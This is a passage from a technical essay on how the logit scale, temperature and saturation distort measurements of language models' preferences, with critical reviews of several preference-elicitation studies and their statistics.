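The logit gap is therefore $\kappa(V_x-V_y)$. A gap of 4 nats could come from a value difference of 4 and a scale $\kappa$ of 1, or a difference of 1 and a scale of 4. Both predict that $x$ wins 98.2% of the time. Multiplying every value by 4 and dividing the scale by 4 leaves the prediction for every pair unchanged, so collecting more choices doesn't separate the values from the scale.

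In models of human choice, the scale κ describes noise. *The Multinomial Logit Model*, a textbook chapter, gives the variance of each option's noise as $\pi^2/(6\kappa^2)$, so the noise at a scale of 4 has a quarter of the standard deviation it has at a scale of 1. A strong preference with a lot of noise can produce the same choice frequencies as a weak preference with little noise.

Bierlaire's *Choice with multiple alternatives* explains that modellers normally set the scale to 1 by convention, because the data identify only the products of the scale and the coefficients. SAS's *The BCHOICE Procedure*, which draws on Kenneth Train's textbook on discrete choice, describes the resulting coefficients as effects relative to the standard deviation of the unobserved factors. The coefficients also depend on the assumed type of noise. Standard logit noise has a variance of about 1.6, so a logit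 model's coefficients are roughly 1.3 times as large as those of a model whose noise has a variance of 1.

The convention does little harm within one group of people, but it can mislead anyone who compares two groups, as Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere told marketing researchers in 1993. If one group's coefficients are all twice as large as another's, its members may care twice as much about everything, or they may answer with half as much noise. Davis, Burton and Kragt describe models that can estimate the groups' relative scale because they assume that the groups share the same preferences and differ only in their noise. When preferences may differ too, the estimates are harder to trust. Hess and Train (2017) point out that the "scale" parameter in many popular models picks up every source of correlation in the data, not just differences in scale.

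Choice frequencies alone also do not establish whether one language model has stronger preferences than another, or whether post-training changed the strength of a model's preferences. The KL weight $\beta$ in preference tuning acts as a hidden scale factor, so two models trained on the same ratings can still differ in scale.

Researchers can estimate consistency and attitudes separately if they assume a formula for each. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, using the choices of five models and 360 people in three games adapted from psychology. In one game, players bet on which colour of box hid a coin. The fitted formula had one parameter for risk aversion and another for how reliably a player chose the option with the higher calculated value. OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 were more consistent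 than people and less risk-averse. The other three models were not more consistent than people, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet was less risk-averse, while GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro were more risk-averse. A model's consistency was therefore a poor guide to its attitude to risk.

### Three options at two scales

Suppose a model values A 1 unit more than B and B 2 units more than C, so it values A 3 units more than C. The table shows how often it would choose the option it values more in each pair, at two scales.

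| Comparison | Difference in value | Scale 1 | Scale 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 73% | 98.2% |
| B over C | 2 | 88% | 99.97% |
| A over C | 3 | 95% | 99.9994% |

The values are the same in both columns, so the gap between B and C is still twice the gap between A and B. But average confidence, the share of answers that pick the majority option, rises from 85% to 99%.

Cycles also become rarer. If a researcher draws one answer for each pair independently, the answers form a cycle when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, or when all three go the other way. At scale 1, the probability is

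$$0.731\times0.881\times0.047+0.269\times0.119\times0.953\approx0.061$$

At scale 4, it is about one in 83,000. Someone comparing the two sets of answers could easily conclude that the second model had more coherent preferences, although both models have the same perfectly coherent ranking.

Mazeika and colleagues interpret rising confidence as a sign that preferences are becoming more complete, and a falling rate of cycles as a sign that they are becoming more transitive. Sharpening alone can raise average confidence. Whether it can also lower the cycle rate depends on how they scored each triple. Their figure gives the probability of cycles "in sampled preferences", which suggests that they drew each preference according to its choice probability, as in the example. If they had instead scored each pair by the option the model is more likely to choose, the cycle rate would depend only on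 the direction of the preferences, so sharpening would not change it.

Even a majority vote over twenty answers doesn't fully remove the effect. If the model picks its favoured option 55% of the time, the other option wins a majority of the twenty answers about 25% of the time. Quadrupling the logit gap raises the 55% rate to 69% and cuts those mistakes to about 2%. Close pairs would then produce fewer false cycles, with no change in which options the model favours.

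### Sharpening can't create an order

Sharpening removes cycles only if the choices already follow an order. Suppose instead that a model picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 60% of the time. If each pair is sampled once, the three choices form a cycle 28% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from coin flips. Quadrupling the scale raises each 60% to 84% and the rate of cycles to 59%. If the choices were completely one-sided, they would always form a cycle.

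A low cycle rate is therefore stronger evidence of a ranking when a model's choices are one-sided. For this reason, the rate below 1% that Mazeika and colleagues found in the largest models they tested is good evidence of something close to a ranking.

The trend across models is weaker evidence. A small model may have a higher cycle rate because it has no stable ranking, or because it has one but follows it less consistently, as in the scale 1 column above. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to compare the options each model favours, with enough answers per pair to identify the favoured option even when the split is close.

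### When every answer is the same

So far the scale has hidden how large the values are, but not their proportions. Once the answers saturate, the proportions disappear too.

Suppose a model picks A over B in all twenty answers. Maximum-likelihood fitting looks for the gap $d$ that makes those answers most probable, and their probability is

$$\left(\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}\right)^{20}$$

Suppose a model chooses option A over option B in all 20 comparisons. Under a Bradley-Terry model, the probability of this result is 0.87 if the utility gap between the options is 5, and 0.999 if the gap is 10. The probability keeps rising towards 1 as the gap grows, so the maximum-likelihood estimate of the gap is infinite. In a larger ranking, some estimated gaps are also infinite if any group of options wins every comparison with the rest. A single option that never loses is enough, and a model that answers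 almost deterministically will usually have one.

Published utilities are finite, so something other than the answers must have limited them. This is often a prior, an assumption made before seeing the data that large gaps in utility are unlikely. The table shows the fitted gap after unanimous answers when the prior is a normal distribution centred on zero.

| Standard deviation of the prior | 20 of 20 answers | 200 of 200 answers |
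|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| 3.2 | 3.9 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 5.8 | 7.8 |

The model behaves identically in every cell, so the reported strength comes from the researcher's prior and the number of questions. A regularisation penalty on squared values has the same effect as this prior.

If the researcher uses neither, the gap reported for unanimous data depends on when the fitting program stops. Plain gradient ascent, for example, improves an estimate in small steps, and each tenfold increase in the number of steps eventually adds about 2.3 to the gap.

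Saturation can also make it impossible to recover the ratio between two differences. If each of the three questions in the example above is asked twenty times at scale 4, there is a 69% chance that all three get unanimous answers. The data then show only that A beats B, B beats C and A beats C. With independent normal priors of standard deviation 1 on the three values, the fit places A 2.2 above B and B 2.2 above C, although the true differences are 1 and 2.

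The Thurstone model in *Utility Engineering* gives each outcome its own variance, so it can fit a unanimous result either by moving two means far apart or by shrinking the variances. The paper also describes an optional last step that adds artificial labels (pseudolabels) for pairs the language model was never asked about, whenever the fitted model predicts the result with enough confidence. Refitting on those labels can increase the estimated difference between two outcomes without any new answers from the language model.

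The fitted utilities run from about −3 to 3, but the width of that range is arbitrary because the scale is. Two differences in utility can therefore be compared within one model, provided its answers aren't saturated, but a higher utility for a kayak in one model than in another doesn't show that the first model cares more about kayaks.

### Risk aversion as a ratio

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) avoids much of this problem by estimating a preference in which the scale cancels. Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models to choose between two investment portfolios. In a typical pair, one portfolio might have an expected return of 5% with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely returns vary) of 10%, and the other an expected return of 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. The model had to decide whether the extra return made up for the extra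 risk.

They start from a mathematical equivalence. Suppose each token $i$ has a logit $u_i$, and the software adds random noise $\epsilon_i$ multiplied by the temperature $T$:

$$U_i=u_i+T\epsilon_i$$

If the noise follows a standard Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve common in choice models, and the software picks the token with the highest total, then it picks each token with exactly its softmax probability. Sampling from a language model is therefore a random utility model in the strict sense. Economists have to assume the shape of the noise in human choices, but when a language model answers with one token, the shape follows from the sampling rule.

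Logits take the place of utilities in this equivalence, but that doesn't make them measurements of value. Buchanan and Foster connect the two with a further assumption, that a logit equals $\kappa V$ plus a constant shared by all the options in a prompt. After temperature is applied, the log-odds between two options are

$$\frac{\kappa}{T}(V_x-V_y)$$

We can estimate only the product of $\kappa/T$ and the value difference from sampled answers. Reading the logits directly removes the temperature $T$ but leaves $\kappa$, so the scale of the value difference is still unknown.

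For the value of a portfolio with expected return $m$ and standard deviation $s$, both in percent, they use

$$V=m-\rho(m^2+s^2)$$

The parameter $\rho$ measures risk aversion. It is positive for a model that dislikes risk, zero for one that cares only about expected return, and negative for one that seeks risk. Writing $R$ for $m^2+s^2$ and $\Delta$ for the difference between the two options, the logit gap becomes

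$$\Delta u=\kappa\,\Delta m-\kappa\rho\,\Delta R$$

A regression of the gap on $\Delta m$ and $\Delta R$ gives two slopes, $\kappa$ and $-\kappa\rho$. Dividing the second by the first and changing the sign gives $\rho$. When only sampled answers are available, each slope is divided by $T$, but $T$ also cancels in the ratio. A researcher could therefore estimate risk aversion without knowing a service's temperature, as long as the temperature stayed constant.

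### Twelve models

The portfolios combined 17 expected returns, from 2% to 18%, with 10 standard deviations, from 10% to 55%. For the main estimates, Buchanan and Foster left out pairs in which one portfolio was better on both measures, because those pairs involve no trade-off. They gave the seven open models up to 680 pairs and read the logits directly. They gave the five commercial models 400 pairs and sampled 20 answers for each presentation. Every pair appeared in both orders. The models answered without reasoning, at a temperature of 1 with top-p turned off.

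| Model | Scale κ | Risk aversion ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.632 | 0.003 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.311 | 0.003 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.482 | 0.004 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.249 | 0.008 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.098 | 0.011 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.039 | 0.009 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.162 | 0.005 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.393 | 0.004 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.284 | 0.005 |
| GPT-4o | 0.381 | 0.007 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.488 | 0.004 |
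| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.044 | 0.004 |

All twelve models were risk-averse. Risk aversion varied by a factor of nearly four, and the scale by a factor of nearly forty. Differences between the models' choice percentages can therefore result much more from scale than from attitudes to risk.

Choice percentages can make similar preferences look very different. Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 4 have nearly the same risk aversion, 0.0048 and 0.0045, so they make nearly the same trade-off between risk and return. Given the two portfolios described earlier, the fitted formula gives the 12% portfolio a value about 5 higher than the other's for both models. But it predicts that Llama chooses the 12% portfolio 69% of the time and Gemma 99.95% of the time.

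Models with different values of $\rho$ require different returns to accept the same increase in risk. To switch from a portfolio with a 5% return and a standard deviation of 20% to one with a standard deviation of 30%, Qwen 3 8B would need a return of about 6.6%, and Ministral about 12%. Changing either model's temperature would not change these figures.

The formula explains between 89% and 98% of the variation in the open models' logits. Buchanan and Foster also tested the method on a preference they had created themselves. They fine-tuned one version of Llama 3.1 8B towards a risk aversion of 0.0001 and another towards 0.0045, then estimated each version's risk aversion from pairs that hadn't appeared in training. The estimates were 0.000087 and 0.004560. They claim that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but by their own standard errors the estimates are about 4 and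 3.5 standard errors from the targets. The estimates are still close enough for most purposes. The test shows that the method recovers a preference that follows the assumed formula, but it is much weaker evidence that an ordinary model's preferences follow that formula.

### Whether the scale stays constant

The method assumes that the scale $\kappa$ is the same for every prompt. If it isn't, a larger logit gap on one pair may reflect a larger $\kappa$ rather than a larger difference in value.

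Buchanan and Foster chose their main pairs to make the estimates precise, which favours large differences in return and risk. In their robustness checks, they repeated the estimates on pairs drawn at random from the same collection. If the scale is constant and the formula is correct, both sets of pairs should give about the same $\kappa$.

| Model | κ, chosen pairs | κ, random pairs | ρ, chosen pairs | ρ, random pairs |
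|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.632 | 0.873 | 0.0033 | 0.0030 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.311 | 0.457 | 0.0031 | 0.0031 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.482 | 2.027 | 0.0045 | 0.0047 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.249 | 0.335 | 0.0079 | 0.0080 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.098 | 0.129 | 0.0114 | 0.0100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.039 | 0.041 | 0.0091 | 0.0096 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.162 | 0.202 | 0.0048 | 0.0051 |

The scale rose by 7% to 47% in all seven models, so the assumption fails. This is probably because logit gaps stop growing in proportion once one portfolio is far better, so a sample with many such pairs has a lower slope. In the random sample, the formula also explained less of the variation, between 48% and 71%. The risk aversion ratio changed by at most 12%, so it was much more robust than the scale.

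Two portfolios have equal value when $\Delta m=\rho\,\Delta R$, and the logit gap between them is then zero whatever the scale. A scale that varies from pair to pair therefore changes how fast the gap grows on either side of indifference but can't move the point of indifference. The regression uses all the pairs, not just those near indifference, so its estimate of that point is only partly protected from variation in scale.

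Changing the wording of the question had a bigger effect. Buchanan and Foster tried a compact version that listed the figures in two short lines. Gemma 4's scale fell by 22% while its risk aversion stayed at 0.0044 to 0.0045, as expected from pure rescaling. But Ministral's risk aversion fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 0.0091 to 0.0002, which is close to indifference to risk. Scale cancels out of the ratio used to measure risk aversion, so a change of scale can't explain these drops. The wording must have changed the trade-off itself.

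Reasoning also changed both the scale and risk aversion. When Buchanan and Foster told four of the open models to explain themselves before choosing, the scale roughly doubled in Qwen 3 8B and rose almost fivefold in Llama 3.1 8B. Risk aversion fell by more than 40% in Llama and Ministral but rose by about a quarter in the other two. One could not have inferred from the sharper answers alone whether a model had become more or less risk-averse.

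### Stable orderings and unstable intensities

Before estimating risk aversion, Buchanan and Foster checked whether the models' choices were consistent enough to describe with a utility function. When one portfolio had a higher return and lower risk, every model favoured it. They also tested whether choices were transitive across triples of portfolios, scoring each pair by which option had the higher probability, which sharpening can't change. Eleven of the models chose transitively in at least 95% of the triples that could be scored, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 86%.

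The strength of the preferences was much less stable. Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the original two. This should leave the odds between the original two unchanged, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. They measured the change in the log-odds, $D$, and turned it into a score:

$$\frac{2}{1+e^{|D|}}$$

A score of 1 means no change. GPT-4o averaged 0.30 and Gemma 4 averaged 0.12, which correspond to shifts of roughly 1.7 and 2.7 nats. A shift of 2.7 nats could turn a 95–5 preference into a 56–44 one without changing its direction.

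The score depends on the scale, however, because $D$ is measured in nats. Llama 3.1 8B had the best score of the twelve models, 0.92, but also the smallest scale. Dividing each shift by the model's $\kappa$ converts it to units of value. In those units, the irrelevant portfolio moved Llama by about 4.2 and Gemma 4 by about 1.8. The conversion is rough because it starts from average scores, but it shows that the scores on this test don't reliably rank the models on their own.

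Buchanan and Foster separated the two effects better in a small training experiment. They fine-tuned three copies of Llama 3.1 8B towards the same risk aversion (0.0001) but different target scales (1, 2 and 4).

| Target scale | Score with an irrelevant option | Approximate shift in nats | Shift divided by scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.11 | 0.28 |

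One proposed explanation for the falling score is that the model becomes more sensitive to the content of the options as the scale grows. Part of the fall is arithmetic, because quadrupling the scale also quadruples the size in nats of a given shift in value. After correcting for this, the shift still nearly triples, and greater sensitivity may account for the rest.

Position bias also affected the strength of preferences more than their direction. For the open models, Buchanan and Foster counted how often position decided the choice, meaning that the model picked the same slot in both orders. This never happened when one portfolio was better in both respects, but it happened in 14% of pairs that involved a trade-off and 42% of pairs to which the fitted formula gave equal value. The average logit gaps for these three groups, after correcting for position, were 6.1, 4.2 and 1.8 nats. A bias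 of one or two nats can decide a choice when the gap is small but makes little difference when it is large.

### Exchange rates between goods

A trade-off ratio, such as risk aversion, measures how much of one thing a model would give up for another. Economists often use money as the common unit. EPFL's *Moneymetric and heteroscedastic specification*, a worked example of modelling travel choices, fixes the coefficient on cost at −1 instead of fixing the scale at 1. The other coefficients are then amounts in Swiss francs that a traveller would pay, and the program estimates the scale separately.

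Mazeika and colleagues used a similar idea to compare quantities of different goods. They asked about outcomes such as a number of lives saved in a country, and fitted a curve for the utility of $N$ units of each good $X$:

$$U_X(N)=a_X\ln N+b_X$$

To find how many units of good $i$ are worth one unit of good $j$, set the two utilities equal. Since $\ln 1=0$, the answer is

$$N_i=e^{(b_j-b_i)/a_i}$$

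Multiplying every utility by 4 makes $b_j-b_i$, the difference in utility between one unit of each good, four times as large. It also multiplies $a_i$ by 4, so the exchange rate doesn't change. Adding the same number to every utility doesn't change the exchange rate either.

Using this method, "Utility Engineering" found that GPT-4o would trade roughly 10 American lives for 1 Japanese life. An error in the overall scale can't have produced that rate, but the rate doesn't show how strongly GPT-4o favours Japanese lives. It requires only that $(b_j-b_i)/a_i$ be about 2.3, so $b_j-b_i$ could be 2.3 with a slope $a_i$ of 1, or 0.23 with a slope of 0.1. If every outcome's variance is 1, the model would choose one Japanese life over one American life 95% of the time in the first case and 56% in the second. A model whose utility changes little with the number of lives can therefore have an extreme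 exchange rate while being nearly indifferent between one life and another.

The curves also depend on the magnitudes of the fitted utilities, so saturation can distort the exchange rates. Unanimous answers on the larger quantities might make the gaps between their fitted utilities too small or too even, which would change $a_i$. Mazeika and colleagues dropped any good whose curve fit had a mean squared error above 0.05. That cut-off is meaningful only on their utility scale, since doubling all the utilities would quadruple the error.

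Researchers can avoid fitted curves by varying one amount until the model switches. Mazeika and colleagues offered a choice between $1,000 now and a different sum in 1 to 60 months, and for each delay found the sum at which either option would be equally likely. The probability of waiting follows an S-shaped curve as the later sum increases. A larger scale makes the curve steeper but doesn't move its midpoint. With greedy decoding, the curve becomes a single step at the same sum, so this method can measure how a model discounts the future even if its answers never vary.

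Finding the midpoint requires questions near indifference, and these are also the most informative for estimating risk aversion from sampled answers. By Buchanan and Foster's formula, the information in each answer is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the choice probability, so an answer to an even choice carries about 38 times as much information as one at a gap of 5 nats. They recommend a broad first round of questions and a second round concentrated near the estimated point of indifference, though in their own study they asked every model the same questions to keep the results comparable. Position decided 42% of the choices near indifference, so a researcher has to ask each of these questions in both orders.

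## What experiments that vary the temperature have found

Researchers who repeat a preference study at several temperatures usually report that the results hardly changed, even though under the sampling formula, halving the temperature turns a 73% choice rate into 88%. The two are mostly compatible because the studies compared rankings, correlations or averages over many questions, all of which can stay the same while individual choices become much more one-sided.

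### Fitted utilities and sample size

Mazeika and colleagues refitted the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini at several temperatures and calculated the Pearson correlation between the fitted means, which equals 1 when two sets of numbers lie on a rising straight line. The correlation stayed above 0.99 for both models. They also varied the number of answers per prompt, normally ten. GPT-4o's means were more sensitive to this change, and the researchers concluded that sample size affects the estimates more than temperature does.

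Their measure makes this conclusion more likely. If a model's true choice rate is 80%, an estimate from ten answers is typically off by about 13 percentage points. Halving the temperature raises the rate to about 94%, a change of similar size. But sampling errors raise the measured rate for some pairs and lower it for others, which scatters the fitted means and lowers the correlation. A lower temperature moves the rates away from 50%, which mainly stretches the utility scale and so leaves a Pearson correlation unchanged. The Thurstone fit can also express sharper answers as smaller variances instead of wider gaps between the means, which the comparison would miss because it covered only the means.

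### Country rankings from temperature 0 to 1

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) ran a more detailed temperature sweep on Llama 3.3 70B in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*. The model compared 15 countries on six traits, four subjective (such as which country has better vibes) and two factual (democracy and life expectancy). It answered either with no surrounding task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script. The researchers asked about all 105 pairs of countries twenty times, in both orders, at each temperature above 0.

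They then compared each lower temperature with temperature 1 for each of the 30 combinations of trait and context. They also tested whether the contexts differed from each other at every temperature above 0, which gives 60 comparisons.

| Temperature | Significant differences from T = 1 (of 30) | Mean rank correlation with T = 1 | Mean shift in rank (of 15 places) | Significant differences between contexts (of 60) |
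|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.976 | 0.54 | not tested |
| 0.2 | 3 | 0.992 | 0.22 | 26 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.22 | 31 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.993 | 0.20 | 25 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 0.993 | 0.21 | 26 |
| 1 | – | – | – | 22 |

Eight of the 150 comparisons with temperature 1 were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce seven or eight. Rewording the prompts moved the rankings slightly more than temperature did, with a mean rank correlation of 0.985 and a mean shift of 0.36 places. Changing the context moved them most. On the subjective traits, the mean rank correlation between contexts was 0.924, and countries moved by a mean of 1.03 places.

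This is useful evidence about the direction of the model's preferences. Llama wrote up to 768 tokens of reasoning before each choice, so temperature affected the reasoning as well as the answer. When it affects both, a lower temperature can reverse which option the model chooses more often. It seldom did so here, at least not by enough to move a country far up or down the ranking.

The significance test is much less informative about the strength of preferences. Trhlik and colleagues used a Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test, which measures how much more often the first country in each pair won in one condition than in the other, and adds up these differences over all the pairs. If the choices followed the single-letter formula, halving the temperature would turn an 80–20 split in one pair into about 94–6, and a 20–80 split in another into about 6–94. The first country would gain 14 points in one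 pair and lose 14 in the other, so the sum would be zero. The test would therefore largely miss a uniform sharpening, unless the favourites were mostly the first country in their pairs or mostly the second.

The test also left out any pair of answers in which the model chose different countries in the two orders, which was about a fifth of the trials. This filter alone makes the data more one-sided. If a model picks a country 60% of the time in each order, it picks that country twice 36% of the time and the other country twice 16% of the time, so the favourite's share of the remaining answers is 69%. Requiring two independent answers to agree squares the odds, as does halving the temperature of a single-letter choice. The data labelled "temperature 1" were therefore about as one-sided as unfiltered data at 0.5.

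The larger drift at temperature 0 has two possible causes. Greedy decoding follows a single line of reasoning, which may not lead to the model's usual answer. The temperature 0 ranking also uses only a twentieth as many answers, because the researchers treated the output as deterministic and ran each question once in each order. Ranking the countries from a single repeat at temperature 1 would show how much drift the smaller sample produces by itself.

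The last column of the table is only weak evidence that lowering the temperature makes differences between contexts easier to detect. Between 25 and 31 of the context comparisons were significant at the lower temperatures, against 22 at temperature 1, and less random answers could explain the increase. But the count doesn't rise steadily as the temperature falls, and rewording the prompts at an unchanged temperature also raised it from 22 to 31. Trhlik and colleagues give a similar explanation for a version without reasoning, in which the model's choices were more often consistent across the two orders and 41 of the 60 comparisons were significant.

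### Scores averaged over many scenarios

In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models at temperature 0 and again at the temperatures their vendors recommend. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3 Max and several Russian systems. Each test scenario is short and offers two defensible courses of action. One set of scenarios contrasts religious with secular values, and the other contrasts obedience with personal freedom. A model's score on each set is the share of its answers that favor the secular or freedom side, with each scenario run 30 or 50 times.

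None of the eleven models' scores changed significantly between the two temperatures on either set. The rank correlation between the models' scores at the two temperatures was 0.989 on the religious–secular set and 0.966 on the other. With eleven models, that is roughly one swap between neighbours in the ranking on the first set and four on the second. Changing the language of the questions or the role the model had to play changed the ranking more.

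Didenko and colleagues call temperature "highly benign", and for comparing models on these scores it mostly is. But the ranking is of models, not of the options a model chooses between, so it could stay the same even if every model became more one-sided. There was also a small real effect. When they split the runs from a single condition in half, the two halves ranked the models almost identically, and the correlations between temperatures were lower than in 99% of those splits. (The panel is a little smaller than it looks, because two of the eleven, Alice AI LLM and YandexGPT, gave identical answers.)

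An average over scenarios can hide sharpening for the same reason as the test on countries. The paper cites two figures from Miller, who argues against evaluating models at temperature 0, and a simple example reproduces both. Suppose a model's probability of choosing the secular option varies across scenarios, with every value from 0 to 1 equally common. Its average score at temperature 1 is 50%. At temperature 0, probabilities above one half become 1 and those below become 0, so the average is still 50%, but the variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4.

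If high probabilities are more common than low ones, the average changes with temperature. For example, when the density of scenarios rises in proportion to the probability, the average is 2/3 at temperature 1. At temperature 0 it rises to 3/4, because three quarters of the scenarios have a probability above one half. The model's leaning has not changed in any scenario.

A stable score therefore has at least two possible explanations. Upward and downward changes may have cancelled out, or the choices may already have been so one-sided at the recommended temperature that lowering it had little effect. The typical model's 99.5% agreement with itself at temperature 0 doesn't help distinguish them, because greedy decoding produces near-total agreement whatever the logit gap. Telling them apart requires the share of scenarios with mixed answers at the higher temperature. The test for a change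 in score was also not very sensitive. It used 112 scenarios per set, and Didenko and colleagues say that detecting a difference of three percentage points usually takes about 1,000.

### Variety inside a single reply

*Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026) found no sign that a lower temperature made repeated answers more alike, which it should at least have done in the studies described so far. The study collected 29 real tests, with 78 choices and 2,073 participants, in which companies had asked people to choose between designs for apps, websites and similar products. GPT-4.1 received the same designs and generated answers for simulated participants, first with temperature and top-p both at 1, then with one of them lowered to 0.2.

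| Setting | Choices where the model's distribution differed significantly from people's | Entropy of the model's choices (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, top-p 1 | 44% | 0.93 |
| Temperature 0.2 | 41% | 0.94 |
| Top-p 0.2 | 38% | 0.94 |

People's choices had an entropy of 0.86, so the model spread its answers more evenly than people did, even at the low temperature settings. Kuric and colleagues interpret this as a lack of firm preference that reducing randomness did not correct.

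The way the answers were collected suggests a simpler explanation. In these three conditions, GPT-4.1 received a description of the whole audience and wrote the answers of 20 participants in one reply. Temperature changes how much one list of answers differs from the next, but the entropy mostly reflects the variety within each list. A list of twelve votes for one design and eight for another has an entropy of 0.97, and the entropy would still be 0.97 if greedy decoding produced exactly that list on every call.

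The top-p result makes it almost certain that the model was writing a plausible mixture of votes, much as it can write down percentages that it can't reproduce over separate calls. If a choice has at most five options and they share all the probability, the most likely one has a probability of at least 20%, so a top-p of 0.2 keeps only that option. Each vote was therefore close to a greedy choice given the text before it, but the entropy was still 0.94.

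Another condition in the same study supports this. When GPT-4.1 answered as one participant per conversation, with temperature and top-p back at 1, the entropy fell to 0.28 and the distributions differed from people's in 91% of the choices. Varying the temperature in that condition would have been much closer to an ordinary repeated forced choice, but the researchers changed only one setting at a time and lowered the temperature only for the group replies.

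Their comparison with people also had limited statistical power. With 78 choices, two settings would have to differ by about 15 percentage points for the difference to be significant under their test, and they ran each low setting only once. The results rule out a large improvement from lowering the temperature, but a modest one remains possible.

### What a correlation leaves out

A high correlation between utilities at two temperatures shows that the broad order is stable, but it doesn't show that preference strength is stable, because multiplying every utility by the same number leaves the correlation unchanged. Suppose a model's utilities, in nats at temperature 1, are 0 for a kayak, 0.2 for a horse and 3 for an apartment. Lowering the temperature to 0.2 multiplies all the gaps by five. The last column of the table shows a different change, in which the model comes to prefer the kayak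 to the horse.

| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.2 | Kayak and horse swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilities (kayak, horse, apartment) | 0, 0.2, 3 | 0, 1, 15 | 0.2, 0, 3 |
| Chooses horse over kayak | 55% | 73% | 45% |
| Chooses apartment over horse | 94.3% | all but one in 1.2 million | 95.3% |
| Chooses apartment over kayak | 95.3% | all but one in 3.3 million | 94.3% |
| Pearson correlation with the first column | – | 1 | 0.993 |
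| Rank correlation with the first column | – | 1 | 0.5 |

At temperature 0.2, every choice rate has changed, one by 18 points, but both correlations are perfect. Someone who knew only the correlations would conclude that temperature had no effect.

The last column shows that a high correlation can also hide a reversed preference. One of the three preferences has reversed, but the Pearson correlation is still above 0.99 because the apartment is so far from the other two items that it dominates the calculation. The rank correlation falls noticeably when two of three items swap places, but among 500 items, one swap between neighbours would lower it by only about a ten-millionth. The set in *Utility Engineering* includes both a kayak and an asteroid impact, so a correlation above 0.99 is strong evidence that the model still ranks disasters below gifts, but much weaker evidence about its choice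 between two gifts.

Trhlik and colleagues found a real example of this in an experiment that varied the context rather than the temperature. Five models compared 50 outcomes, including money, human lives and the rescue of animals, in five contexts. The average rank correlation between contexts was 0.96. For each pair of outcomes, the researchers divided one utility by the other in each context and compared the largest ratio with the smallest. For the median pair, the largest was 2.47 times the smallest. Part of that difference comes from sampling noise, which would make the five estimates differ even if the true ratio stayed the same. But multiplying every utility by the same factor wouldn't change these ratios, so the spacing between outcomes can apparently change a good deal while the overall ranking hardly changes.

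### When there is nothing left to sharpen

Recording choice rates instead of correlations avoids this problem, but if the answers are saturated, a sweep can find no effect for the opposite reason, that the minority answer is too rare to appear at any temperature tested. GPT-4o's answers to the request for a 70–30 mixture would appear unaffected by temperature in such a test, since twenty answers have a 99% chance of being identical even at temperature 2.

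Summary scores can reach a ceiling in the same way. Trhlik and colleagues measured how much higher each model ranked the seven countries of the Global North than the eight of the Global South. The gap between the two groups' average ranks can be at most 7.5 places, when all seven northern countries come first. On the two factual traits, Llama 3.3 70B's gap was already 7.50 in every context at temperature 1, so sharpening could not have raised it. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not part of their temperature sweep, left even less room for change on life expectancy. In 104 of the 105 country pairs, the same country won every answer that counted, which is unsurprising for a question of fact. A sweep over those pairs would find stable results even if temperature changed the underlying gaps.

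The direction of a sweep matters too, because rare answers become more likely only when the temperature rises. With a gap of 5 nats between two answers, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 cuts the chance of twenty identical answers from 87% to 21%. But Trhlik and colleagues lowered the temperature from 1 to 0, and Kuric and colleagues ruled out temperatures above 1 because the output can become incoherent.

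### What a sweep should report

The results of a temperature sweep should start with the share of saturated (unanimous) pairs at each temperature, since this shows how much room there was to find an effect. Suppose 80 of a study's 100 pairs are unanimous at every setting and the other 20 have a gap of 0.5 nats. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the favourite's share in those 20 pairs from 62% to 73%. Averaged over all 100 pairs, the rise is only about two points, which a reader would probably dismiss.

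Researchers should report choice rates on the close pairs separately. For one pair, they would need about 290 answers at each temperature to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 62% to 73%, but they could instead use fifteen similar pairs with twenty answers each. They have to identify the close pairs, and the favourite in each, from a separate batch of answers. Otherwise luck inflates the starting rate, as it does for the coin-flip baseline in *Utility Engineering*, and the fall back to the true rate in the next batch could cancel out a real sharpening. They should also report results for the two option orders separately, because averaging them hides any sharpening of position bias.

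The slope between the utilities fitted at two temperatures measures how much the strength of the preferences changed. For single-letter choices, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 should double every gap between utilities, so plotting the new utilities against the old ones should give a line with a slope of about 2. The correlation can't show this, because it could be 0.99 whether the gaps doubled, stayed the same or halved. The slope is meaningful only if both fits use the same fixed variances and neither rescales the utilities to a standard spread, which would force the slope towards 1. Trhlik and colleagues avoided such rescaling in their utility experiment by fixing the outcome "no change" at zero in every context. Saturated pairs also flatten the slope, because the fitting method limits how far apart it places two options when one never loses to the other.

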